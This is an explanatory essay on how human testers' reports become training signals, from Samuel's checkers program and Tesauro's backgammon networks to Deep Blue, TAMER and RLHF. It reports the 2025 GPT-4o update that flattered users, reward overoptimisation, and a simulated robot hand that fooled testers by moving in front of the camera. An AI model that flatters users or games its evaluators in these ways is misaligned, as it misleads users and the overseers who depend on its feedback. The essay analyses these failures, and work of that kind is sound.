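# Training AI systems on the mistakes human testers find, from checkers programs to preference-based fine-tuning

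## How a tester's finding becomes a training signal

Testers try out an AI system and report where it goes wrong, and engineers turn those reports into training data that changes how the system behaves. The system may be a checkers program that gives away a piece, a simulated robot that falls over, or a language model (a program that writes text one fragment at a time) that gets a sum wrong. A *tester* is anyone who examines the system's behaviour and reports on it. Research papers also use the terms labeller, annotator, rater and trainer.

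*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) uses "training signal" to mean information about which behaviours are better and which are worse. A computer can calculate this information for a video game, so a system learning to play one doesn't need testers. But nobody knows how to write that calculation for a summary of a novel, so the signal has to come from people.

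### Policy, weights, loss and reward

A *policy* is the part of a system that chooses what to do next, whether that is a move, an action or the next word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. It reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off, and its policy is the rule that links the two, such as "on below 70°F". The 70 is an adjustable number, called a *weight* in machine learning. A thermostat needs only one weight, but Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has about 405 billion. That is far too many for anyone to set by hand, so training sets them.

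Engineers measure a system's error with a *loss*, a number that is large when the output is far from the recorded target and small when it is close. Suppose the thermostat's weight, the temperature at which it switches, is 62, and its owner has written down 70. If the loss is the squared gap, it is 64. Moving the weight to 66 lowers the loss to 16, and moving it to 70 lowers it to zero. Training a large network adjusts all the weights together. The training program works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

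A *reward* requires less from whoever supplies it, because they don't have to state the 70. In Lambert's version, the thermostat earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and training, here called reinforcement learning, makes the choices that led to points more likely. The system has to learn by trial and error because a reward grades only what it did, without showing what it should have tried. The grading is even coarser for language models because, as Lambert notes, one reward usually covers a whole response, including both the good words and the bad.

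Testers could supply the rewards themselves, but training needs far more rewards than people can produce. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes human ratings as costly, slow and inconsistent. So engineers usually use a limited set of reports to train a *reward model*, which predicts how testers would judge new behaviour. Training a policy to score well on that model is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

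### The cycle of work

Whatever the system, the work goes round in the same order:

1. The system acts: it plays a game, moves a robot arm or answers a question.
2. A tester examines what it did.
3. The tester records the finding in some fixed form.
4. Engineers convert the record into a loss or a reward.
5. Training adjusts the weights.
6. Testers examine the changed system, and the next round begins.

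*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the conversion in step 4 as translating a raw measurement into a target (the stretch of behaviour that the tester meant) paired with a value. This is trivial when the tester presses a button. When the tester makes a remark, somebody has to choose a translation method. A simple one is a sentiment classifier that turns each remark into −1, 0 or +1. "You multiplied wrongly but the rest is fine" might then enter training as just −1, or even as 0.

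How a report was collected also affects how it should be interpreted. People tend to volunteer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they feel strongly, so the same taxonomy advises against treating these votes like solicited ones. When engineers ask testers for feedback, the engineers choose what to show. The system in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) showed the person pairs of clips for which its prediction of their preference was most uncertain.

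Step 6 exists because a trained system makes different mistakes from the version the testers saw. Wu and colleagues collected comparisons on outputs from their current best policy, retrained, and repeated this over many rounds. According to Lambert, when a company buys the reports from an outside supplier, a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer discards a larger share of the early batches for poor quality and hopes the data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. Reports that arrive before the training code can use them often become outdated. Even a smaller contract, in Lambert's example, costs about 500,000 dollars.

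### Five forms of report

Suppose a tester asks a system how much change is due when someone buys six 7-dollar tickets with a 50-dollar note. The system answers, "6 × 7 = 48. 50 − 48 = 2. The change is 2 dollars." The correct product is 42, so the change should be 8 dollars. The tester could report this failure in any of five forms.

| Form | What it records | For the ticket answer | What it leaves out |
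|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | What the system should have done instead | "6 × 7 = 42. 50 − 42 = 8. The change is 8 dollars." | How bad the original was, and which other answers would have done as well |
| Score | How good or bad one behaviour was | 2 out of 10 | The right answer, the place of the slip, and what another tester means by a 2 |
| Comparison | Which of two behaviours is better | Beside a second attempt, "6 × 7 = 42. 50 − 42 = 12", the tester prefers the second | That both answers are wrong |
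| Step label | Which part of an output is wrong | First step wrong; second step a valid subtraction from a wrong number | What the first step should have been |
| Failing input | An input on which the system behaves badly | The ticket question itself | Everything about the answer |

Before testers start, their instructions need a rule for labeling a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Otherwise, some testers will mark the second step wrong because its result is wrong, others will mark it correct because 50 − 48 is 2, and the labels will be inconsistent.

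Each form reaches training by its own route. A score gives a reward model a number to match: if the model predicted 6 and the tester gave 2, the squared error is 16. A comparison contains no number, so engineers use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the preferred answer the value *a* and the other answer the value *b*, the predicted probability of the tester's choice is

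P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and the loss is −ln P. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 the model has the order backwards, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Swap the two values and P rises to 0.73 while the loss falls to 0.31 (the numbers are again an illustration). Only the difference between the values counts, which is why a reward model that learns from comparisons alone can rank two wrong answers perfectly well and still have no notion that either is wrong.

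Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use squared error for scores and this formula for comparisons. They also apply the formula to corrections, treating each one as a comparison in which the corrected behaviour beats the original. A correction can also be used without a reward model. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several forms of feedback, mentions training the policy directly to reproduce what the tester supplied. Step labels work like scores, with one target for each step. Engineers can't compute a loss from a failing input until somebody attaches a correction, score, comparison or step label to it, but they can test every later version of the system on that input to see whether it still fails.

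The conversion can also discard detail that testers recorded. Lambert reports that some early language-model projects let people rate their preference on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", then reduced the rating to a plain A or B for the reward model.

For the ticket question, every form of feedback except the failing input takes the tester almost the same effort. Anyone who judges the answer honestly has to do the sum first, even to give a thumbs-down, and typing the correct figures afterwards takes a few seconds. A failing input takes no time to write down, but the tester may have to try dozens of other questions to find it.

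When outputs are long, testers spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people judged pairs of long answers about documents. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds on average, and also marking the passages they liked or disliked, with reasons, raised the total to 455 seconds, only 9% more. This seems to conflict with *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where a judgement took under a minute and spoken reasons took roughly five times as long. But those evaluators judged quickly and explained themselves afterwards, in a separate stage. The two results would be consistent if giving detail takes little extra time while the tester is already reading closely, but much more when the tester has to come back to do it.

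Corrections are the form of feedback most likely to exceed the budget, because the tester has to produce something instead of only reacting. CH-Wang and colleagues note that editing a model's text by hand is often mentally demanding and hard to scale.

The evidence that people compare faster than they score is weaker than commonly assumed. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants took about ten seconds per caption and were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them from 1 to 5. They found comparing more natural, because when rating they often had to reread the caption and recalibrate. Comparing may save more time on tasks that take more thought.

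*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid crowdworkers 18 dollars an hour and collected 4,000 ratings and 2,000 rankings for about 1,000 dollars, or about 17 cents a judgement. Expert testers working on hard material would cost far more.

### Three uses of a finding

A tester's finding becomes a training signal only when it enters the data from which training computes a loss or reward. A finding can also lead an engineer to change the program by hand or a manager to hold back a release, but neither of these is training. Companies often do all three at once, which makes it easy to credit training with a repair that somebody made by hand.

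One episode from April 2025 contains every use. OpenAI had updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

- **Training data.** The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.
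- **Release decision.** Before launch some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. The automatic evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, so OpenAI launched anyway. It later called this the wrong call.
- **Change by hand.** Late on the Sunday after the launch, staff edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On the Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

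The edit to the prompt did not change the model's weights. Such a fix works within hours, but the tendency remains in the model and may reappear when someone rewrites the prompt. In its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts.

OpenAI could not train the model on the testers' unease in this way. Their finding that the model was "slightly off" was correct in this case, but it gave no target or value to train on, and the release tests included no evaluation for flattery that could have turned it into a number.

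### What testers report and what is good

Training optimizes for the scores testers give, even when those scores are mistaken. Suppose a tester in a hurry sees two neat lines of arithmetic, misses the error 6 × 7 = 48, accepts the answer "the change is 2 dollars" and gives it 9 out of 10. This is a *false pass*, a wrong output that a tester accepts as right. Using that score as a reward makes the model more likely to repeat the error. Nothing in the cycle would flag the problem, and the average score would go up.

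The reward signal can be wrong because testers misjudge the behaviour or because the reward model mispredicts the testers. Lambert calls the signal at best a proxy, and training too hard against an imperfect proxy leads to *overoptimisation*, where the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls. More reports of the same kind help the reward model predict its testers, but they do not correct an error that the testers share. In one case, testers judged that a simulated robot hand had grasped an object when the hand had only moved in front of the camera.

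Judgements about the tickets can at least be factually wrong, but much of what testers judge is less clear-cut. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the feedback behind RLHF as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Enough data will average out the noise but not the subjectivity. Before anyone can call a subjective report mistaken, they have to decide whose judgement it was meant to represent.

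*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for testers. They may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers can then overrule them freely. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, and then the designers should not correct them.

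This choice affects how to treat disagreement between testers. If they stand in for the designers, disagreement is error, and it makes sense to drop people who diverge. But if they represent the public, the process is supposed to capture their disagreement, so dropping the dissenters damages the data. Coyne finds published projects that inadvertently mix these aims, for instance in instructions that ask for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without specifying by whose standard.

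### Chronology

From 2008 to 2024 the entries draw on Lambert's history of the field.

- **1959–1967:** Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusts its own weights, in the later work against moves from expert play.
- **Late 1980s:** Gerald Tesauro trains backgammon networks on human experts' judgements of moves.
- **2008:** TAMER, a method for training an agent by hand, learns a reward model from people's scores of its actions.
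- **2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind train game and robot agents on comparisons between short clips.
- **2019:** OpenAI researchers carry the method over to language models.
- **2022:** InstructGPT establishes the standard RLHF recipe, and ChatGPT follows it.
- **2023:** Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.
- **2024:** The Tülu 3 project names "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which an automatic check takes the tester's place.
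- **2025:** OpenAI withdraws its flattering GPT‑4o update within days of launch.
- **2026:** Leading developers put each model through many rounds of training and still guard their human comparisons as a competitive asset.

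## Supplying the correct move in checkers, backgammon and chess

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM and later at Stanford, wrote a checkers program that chose its moves by looking a few turns ahead and scoring each position it reached with an *evaluation function*. This function measured some 27 properties of the board, such as whether a side fully controlled its back row, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results.

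People had to think of the properties, and Samuel consulted some of the best players in the world. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he described them as "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words". But players can make good moves without being able to explain them, and the checkers literature contained many moves that masters had made.

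### Learning from book games

Samuel put about 250,000 positions from master play on magnetic tape. Most came from drawn games, and when a game had a winner, he used only the winner's moves. The program went through each game first from one side and then from the other. At every position it chose a move, compared it with the master's move (the "book move") and adjusted its evaluation function. It then played the book move and continued. It processed 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in a real game.

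A book move is a correction, but it does not come from a tester. The masters chose these moves in their own games, without seeing what the program did.

The adjustment rested on counting. Take one property of the board and one recorded position. For each legal move that the master passed over, the program checked whether the property came out lower or higher than it did after the book move. Call the running total of lower cases L and of higher cases H. Then

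C = (L − H) / (L + H)

C is +1 for a property that is always highest after the book move, −1 for one that is always lowest, and near zero for one unrelated to good play. Samuel tried several more elaborate ways of setting the weights, but using C itself as each property's weight worked best. He divided the game into six phases, and C for control of the back row was 0.33 in the opening and 0.81 in the fifth phase.

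A weighted sum can't express that one property is valuable only in combination with another. Samuel's newer design replaced the sum with what he called signature tables, and he credits its first version to Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT. Each table covered a small group of properties and held a separate value for every combination of them. Samuel used the book moves to fill the tables. Whenever a combination appeared after a move that the master had passed over, it got one mark against. When it appeared after the book move, it got as many marks in its favour as there were other moves. The value in the table was again the difference between the two counts divided by their sum.

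Samuel measured how well each design had learned by applying the same formula to the whole evaluation function. L was now the number of alternatives that the program rated below the book move, and H the number it rated equal or higher. The weighted sum levelled off at C = 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the signature tables kept improving and reached 0.48 after about 175,000.

These look like correlation coefficients, and Samuel calls them that, but they convert into something plainer. Write N for all the alternatives, so that H = N − L. Then

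C = (L − (N − L)) / N = 2L/N − 1, and so L/N = (1 + C) / 2

The signature tables, with C = 0.48, rated 74% of the alternatives below the book move. The weighted sum, with C = 0.26, rated 63% below it. A program that ordered moves at random, with no ties, would rate 50% below it.

A program that ranks three quarters of the alternatives correctly can still often pick the wrong move, because one alternative ranked above the book move is enough. On 895 test moves, the signature tables ranked no alternative level with or above the book move 38% of the time, and exactly one 26% of the time. (This is consistent with the three-quarters figure. The full breakdown averages 1.3 alternatives level with or above the book move. If those are 26% of all the alternatives, a typical position had five alternatives, or six legal moves, and Samuel's own estimate for checkers is about six.) Samuel added the 38%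 and the 26% and took 64% as a fair estimate of how often the program would choose an acceptable move without looking ahead, because two equally good moves are common. That seems generous to me, since it counts every case with one alternative level with or above the book move as a success, whether or not that alternative was any good.

The same problem affects the training. Samuel acknowledged that his method treats the book move as the only correct one, when there may be several good moves and the book is sometimes wrong. He argued that the errors should cancel out if the books are usually right and the adjustments are small and numerous. A passed-over move also lost only one mark each time it appeared because, as he put it, some other authority might have recommended it. These measures work for scattered errors but not for a mistake that all the books share, which turned out to matter a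 good deal in backgammon.

A second weakness, which Samuel only partly noticed, was that the program learned only from the kinds of position that masters get into, because it always returned to the master's line. Even after 100,000 positions, some table entries were blank. Samuel found it reassuring that combinations missing from the books would also be rare in play. But a program that looks ahead evaluates many positions that never reach the board, and with the blanks unfilled, its play was erratic until it had learned a fairly large amount. He filled them by averaging related entries.

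### What the checkers players reported

Samuel also had testers, but their reports helped him less than the books did. An earlier version of the program played six games against R. W. Nealey, the United States blind checkers champion, drawing five and losing one. L. W. Taylor, a checkers analyst, picked out the program's six poorest moves. Samuel reran those positions with 20 properties in the sum instead of 15, and nothing improved. With only 10, the program did distinctly better on two of them. Samuel drew no strong conclusion from this because the smaller version might have made worse errors in positions nobody had tried, which is a risk whenever someone repairs a system against a short list of known failures.

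Several masters told Samuel that the program had no strategy and treated every position as a new problem instead of following a plan for several moves. This was probably good criticism, but he couldn't tell from it which number to change. He tried to act on it by finding the two tables that mattered most in the current position and doubling their influence for the rest of the look-ahead. The results disappointed him, and he dropped the idea.

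The book learning, by contrast, clearly worked as learning, but it is less clear that it made the program strong. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of his games against it by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. Hellman played the weighted-sum version, and Samuel still described the program in 1967 as unable to outplay masters.

In 1959, Samuel's checkers program could already follow book games and count how many moves it rated above and below the master's. Samuel used these counts only as a measurement, and the program's learning did not take into account that the book move was probably the best one.

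### Scoring backgammon moves

In backgammon, two players race their men around a track of 24 points according to rolls of the dice. A man alone on a point can be hit and must start again, while two or more men "make" the point and block the opponent. Looking ahead is hard because the dice raise the number of possible continuations to over 400 at each turn, so a program has to judge positions largely without looking ahead.

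*A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (Tesauro and Sejnowski, 1987) described a neural network that learned from moves scored by a human player. Gerald Tesauro, a strong player, gathered 3,202 positions, each with a roll of the dice, and scored moves from −100 for the worst possible to +100 for the best. The network learned to reproduce his scores. During play, another program listed the legal moves and the system chose the one with the highest predicted score.

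A roll typically allows about 20 moves, and scoring them all would have meant some 64,000 judgements, so Tesauro left most moves blank. Human reports often have such gaps. If training ignores them, the network gets few examples of bad moves and may learn to rate every move highly. Tesauro and Sejnowski skipped a blank move most of the time and otherwise gave it a random score between −65 and +35. The average was slightly negative because they guessed that a move the expert left blank was probably poor. With this crude method, their best network won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, compared with 45% for a network trained without the random scores.

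The number of training positions mattered much less. A network trained on half the positions won 58% of its games against Gammontool, and a matching network trained on all of them won 57%, a difference within the error of about five points. The choice of positions did matter. Positions taken straight from games repeated a few common principles so often that the network learned those too well and failed to learn the rare ones. Tesauro and Sejnowski had to remove some of the positions that showed common principles and construct examples of the rare ones.

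The network also tended to pile men onto certain points, especially its own 5 point, when it should have been spreading them to make new ones. Tesauro and Sejnowski traced this to the way they described moves to the network. One input switched on whenever a move left a made point with a different number of men from before. That covered both making the point, which is often excellent, and adding a third or fourth man to it, which often isn't. Because Tesauro had rightly given high scores to making the 5 point, the network learned a large positive weight for this input and so also favoured piling on. Someone looking only at the behaviour might have suspected bad scores or asked for more examples of piling marked as wrong, but more scoring would not have fixed the problem. After Tesauro and Sejnowski gave the two events separate inputs, the piling stopped and the network played significantly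 better overall.

A correct report can train a wrong habit if the system's inputs do not distinguish the case the tester praised from a different case. A consistent fault that the reports do not reward is a sign of this problem.

### A match that misled on points

Tesauro played 20 games against a later version of the network and lost 11 to 9, but after reviewing the moves he attributed the loss to the dice. The network had made no serious mistake in 11 of the games and had won 6 of those, which seemed reasonable. In the other 9 it had made at least one potentially fatal blunder, comparable to dropping a piece in chess, yet it had won 5, when one or two wins would have been more likely. With one or two wins in those games, it would have won 7 or 8 of the 20, or 35 to 40%, which Tesauro and Sejnowski gave as its real strength against experts.

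In this case the tester's assessment of individual moves was a better guide than the match score, and far more useful for fixing the mistakes. The mistakes fell into recognisable categories, and Tesauro and Sejnowski planned to write more examples by hand for each of the worst categories. They were confident that a reasonable number of examples would remove many of the blunders.

They were much less hopeful about the subtle errors, many of which arose because the network lacked a concept such as timing. A blunder has a local cause that a few examples can isolate, but timing depends on how the whole board will develop over several turns, and it shows up differently in every position. They thought the network might therefore need an intractably large number of examples, or else new inputs or a different method of training. Part of the trouble was that the feedback was a score, which marked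 a move as bad without giving the reason. The network also rated each move alone, with no information about the alternatives.

### Comparing two positions

In 1988, Tesauro changed the form of the expert's report. He argued in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts constantly make choices but don't naturally think in absolute scores. He therefore played 400 games against himself and recorded only each position, the legal moves and the move he picked.

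Each recorded choice yields many comparisons, because the chosen move was preferred to every other legal move. Samuel's L and H were counts of the same kind of comparison. The network received two positions, each resulting from a possible move, and had to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was.

An ordinary network trained this way could contradict itself. It might favour A over B when A came first and B over A when B came first, or it might rate A above B, B above C and C above A, which leaves no best move. Tesauro ruled out both by construction. He split the network into two halves with identical weights. One half saw only position *a* and reduced it to a single number, *v(a)*. The other did the same for *b*. The two numbers entered the final unit with opposite signs, so the answer depended only on

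v(a) − v(b)

Swapping the two positions flips the sign of the difference between their scores, which reverses the answer. Because numbers can always be ranked, the preferences can't be circular. For example, if three positions score 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the program prefers the first to both of the others, whatever order they are presented in. The program needed to store only one half, because the other was a copy.

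Tesauro trained separate networks for five classes of position and compared them with networks trained on the same games to score single moves. He held back 200 test positions per class.

| Test | Scoring single moves | Comparing positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Tesauro's choice: general play, the largest class | 58% | 65% |
| Bringing one's own men home | 54% | 60% |
| Opponent bringing men home | 60% | 66% |
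| Taking one's own men off the board | 82% | 83% |
| Opponent taking men off | 56% | 54% |
| Games won against Gammontool | 59% of 500 | 64% of 2,000 |
| Games won against Tesauro | about 35% of 100 | 42% of 400 |

Tesauro called the seven-point gain in general play huge. But with 200 test positions, each of those percentages has a standard error of more than three points, so some of the gap may be luck. The games against Gammontool are better evidence of a real improvement, and they measure winning, which is the actual goal. The comparison network for general play had only about 300 weights, while the one that scored moves had 8,000.

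Tesauro now wrote that the older network had made an atrocious mistake about every other game, and that an alarming fraction of these mistakes had seemed random. This seems to conflict with the 1987 account, which described the mistakes as "not at all random", but perhaps he had seen more games by then. The new network's mistakes were rarer, less severe and easier to understand, and he suspected that dropping the random scores for blank moves was part of the reason. If so, those scores had also harmed the first network's play, even though adding them had rescued it.

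Each half of Tesauro's network has the same basic design as a reward model for a language model. It turns one item into one number, and only the difference between two numbers matters, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Tesauro hoped the number would be an absolute evaluation, eventually good enough to decide when to raise the stakes in a game. But comparisons alone can't determine which number corresponds to equal chances for the two sides.

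Tesauro's program only had to pick the best of about 20 legal moves. The values need to be more reliable in RLHF, because the policy can choose from a practically unlimited range of outputs and errors can do more harm.

### A grandmaster at work on Deep Blue

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and won the return match in May 1997. Between the matches, it had a full-time tester to find its faults, which neither Samuel's program nor Tesauro's networks had. According to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin from August 1996 to test the machine and develop its knowledge of chess. He had already beaten a smaller version of it 2–0. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, recall that this result did much to convince them to choose him.

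The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes how Benjamin played position after position against the machine, looked for situations it evaluated poorly, and filled notebooks with his observations. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, then turned these observations into code, a task he called "a problem of articulation".

Benjamin gave the example of the rook, which is most powerful on a file (a column of the board) that no pawns obstruct. Whenever Deep Blue could open a file for its rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early, because its evaluation function gave the rook credit only once the file was open. Benjamin's remedy was to award points for the rook's position even before the exchange, since it was already well placed. The finished machine had a rule of this kind. According to Campbell and colleagues, it treated a pawn that could capture an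 enemy pawn as partly transparent, and gave the rook behind it about half the value of an open file. They don't say that the rule came from Benjamin's notebooks, but it matches his complaint, and they regard it as critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

A book move would have shown only that the program should play something other than the exchange in one position, and training would have spread the correction over whatever weights happened to be involved. Benjamin gave the reason, which applies to every position in which a rook stands behind such a pawn. However, a programmer had to turn that reason into code, and Hoane would have had little to write if Benjamin's report had been as vague as the one Samuel's masters gave him about strategy.

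Corrections that required a new feature also had to arrive before Deep Blue's chip was made, because the evaluation function was built into it. The 1997 version recognised about 8,000 features, up from around 6,400, and Campbell and colleagues say that a number of the new ones addressed specific problems from the 1996 match and from test games against Benjamin. Once the chip existed, the team could still adjust the weight of each feature, but if they needed a new one, they had to do without it or improvise a substitute from the existing features.

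With help from three other grandmasters, Benjamin also wrote most of the opening book, a list of about 4,000 positions with prepared moves. The machine checked each position in overnight runs, but people made all of these changes by hand rather than by training the machine.

### What the Deep Blue team automated

The Deep Blue team set the great majority of the program's weights by hand, but automatic analysis helped in two cases. In the first, the team repeatedly adjusted the weights of selected features by small steps in whatever direction seemed better. If a weight kept drifting, they took this as a hint that the feature needed more context and examined it themselves. The features they found this way included rooks on files and king safety, and they changed both substantially for 1997.

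In the other case, they used Tesauro's comparison training on the weights for pawn shelter, the wall of pawns in front of a king. The team found that the hand-set weights were systematically too low and raised them before the match. Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that play improved. Experts had set the weights too low even though their own choices of move contained the information needed to correct them. Samuel's masters had similarly been better at playing well than at explaining how they did it.

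Grandmaster games also influenced Deep Blue's moves without any training. An "extended book" summarised 700,000 games and gave a bonus to moves that grandmasters had played in the current position. The bonus depended on how often and how recently they had played the move, how strong they were, how the games ended, and whether commentators had marked the move as strong or weak. It was worth at most half a pawn, so Deep Blue's search could still lead it to choose a different move.

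Fitting weights to expert moves had mixed results in other programs. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* lists Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, among the chess programs that used it. But when Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried Deep Thought's approach on the checkers program Chinook in 1990, it produced nothing as good as the weights they had tuned by hand. One reason to expect such failures is that a program can agree with a grandmaster on nine moves out of ten and lose the game on the tenth, as Tesauro's first network often risked doing.

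The victory over Kasparov can't show how much Benjamin's testing achieved, because the 1997 machine had more than twice as many chips as the earlier one, along with the new features, weights and openings. The match was also a small sample of six games. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that later analysis showed to be a draw, and lost the sixth after a well-known opening blunder.

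### Learning from the result of the game

By then backgammon programs had moved away from expert labels. Tesauro had trained an earlier program, Neurogammon, on recorded expert games. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes its successor, which started from random weights, played both sides of the game, and learned from who won.

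The difficulty is that a game has one result and dozens of moves. TD-Gammon's network estimated the expected result at every position. After each move, training pulled the earlier estimates towards the newer one:

change in weights = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and ∇Yₖ is how sensitive the estimate at move k is to each weight. The constant α sets the size of the step, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The program gets outside information about winning only at this point, and over many games that information spreads back to its estimates of opening positions.

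A network that had played 200,000 games against itself, with only the raw board as input, was about as good as Neurogammon, which was trained on expert games and used hand-designed inputs. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network the hand-designed inputs too, it played better than every earlier backgammon program. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

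Some of this came from quantity, since no expert could have labelled 200,000 games. But TD-Gammon also avoided mistakes that the experts shared, which more of their labels would not have corrected. For about 30 years nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a man to the 5 point, where the opponent could hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured moving one of the two rearmost men instead. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and within a few years the old move had almost vanished from serious play. An expert labelling positions in 1988 would very probably have marked the old move as correct, and a network would then have scored higher on agreement with the expert by repeating the mistake.

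Rollouts settled such disputes. In a rollout, a program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and counts the results. Using TD-Gammon to evaluate its own preferred moves this way is somewhat circular, since a flaw in its play could bias the count. Tesauro answered that rollouts had proved reliable for most ordinary positions even with much weaker programs. The tournament results also provided a separate check.

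Robertie still found small technical errors in the program's endgame play. The analyst Kit Woolsey thought its general judgement was far better than his own, but he identified particular kinds of position in which a person could calculate a better move.

This was possible partly because a computer could simulate the whole game and so produce as much experience as training needed. Tesauro pointed out that other tasks may lack this advantage. A program that learns to trade shares, for example, might have only a fixed set of past prices. He also doubted that self-play would work as easily in games without dice, where a program may keep exploring the same narrow set of positions. Go programs have since solved that problem, though testers have continued to find positions that defeat them.

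The second condition is that the rules define success. In backgammon, the first player to take all their men off the board wins, so a program can determine the winner without human judgment. No such rules determine whether one summary of a novel is better than another, so someone has to read the summaries a model writes and compare them.

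## Scoring and comparing the behaviour of game and robot agents

Researchers used people's judgements to train agents, programs that play a game or control a robot, before they used them to train language models. In the earliest methods, a tester scored the agent while it was acting. In later methods, the tester watched two short clips of behaviour and chose the better one.

### Pressing a key for good or bad

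Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, trained an agent using only a person's approval and disapproval. In their experiments the tester watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. From these presses the program learned a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the score the tester would give to action *a* in situation *s*. At each step, the program did the following:

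1. It read the tester's score *h* since the last step.
2. If *h* was not zero, it calculated the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and shifted the model's weights to reduce it.
3. It predicted the score for every action now available and took the action with the highest prediction.

When the tester pressed nothing, the program skipped the second step, because the tester might have been satisfied or might have stopped watching. Tesauro had faced the same problem with the backgammon moves he left unscored, and gave some of them random scores.

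The agent never tried actions at random. If it chose a bad action, the tester's disapproval lowered the prediction for that action until the agent switched to one with a higher prediction. This works only if the tester notices that the current behaviour could be better.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the next score, on the assumption that the tester has already thought about the consequences. In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's test tasks, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. A tester who understands this will approve of reversing, but one who rewards only visible progress towards the top will train the car to push uselessly against the hill. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes more generally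 that TAMER learns a bad policy when the feedback covers only immediate results. Testers therefore need to be told whether their scores should reflect an action's likely consequences.

### Which action a late press refers to

The car in Mountain Car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and people need at least 200 to react. By the time a tester pressed a key, the action they meant was already over. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, dealt with this by dividing each press among the recent actions. An action's share, which they call its credit, is the probability that the tester meant that action:

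credit = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over the period when the action was on screen

Here *x* is the time before the press, and *f* is an assumed distribution of reaction times. For Mountain Car, they assumed any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, the credits are as follows.

| When the action was on screen | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
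|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds before the press | None | 0% |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The program then mixes the descriptions of these actions in the same proportions, predicts a score for the mixture and uses the error to correct the weights. A bad action that happened next to a good one will sometimes receive part of the good one's praise. Over many presses, though, the good action should receive more praise, because the actions around it vary.

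### Tetris in three games

Tetris did not need this division because the agent placed less than one piece per second. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Each did two practice runs before the one that counted. Knox and Stone told them that practice would take about 10 minutes and the real session about 15.

By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. At that stage, the best rival method Knox and Stone found in the literature cleared about 5 lines, and it peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods had learned nothing by the third game but eventually cleared far more lines. One reached 3,183 after 1,500 games, and a genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best of each generation, reached 586,103 after 3,000.

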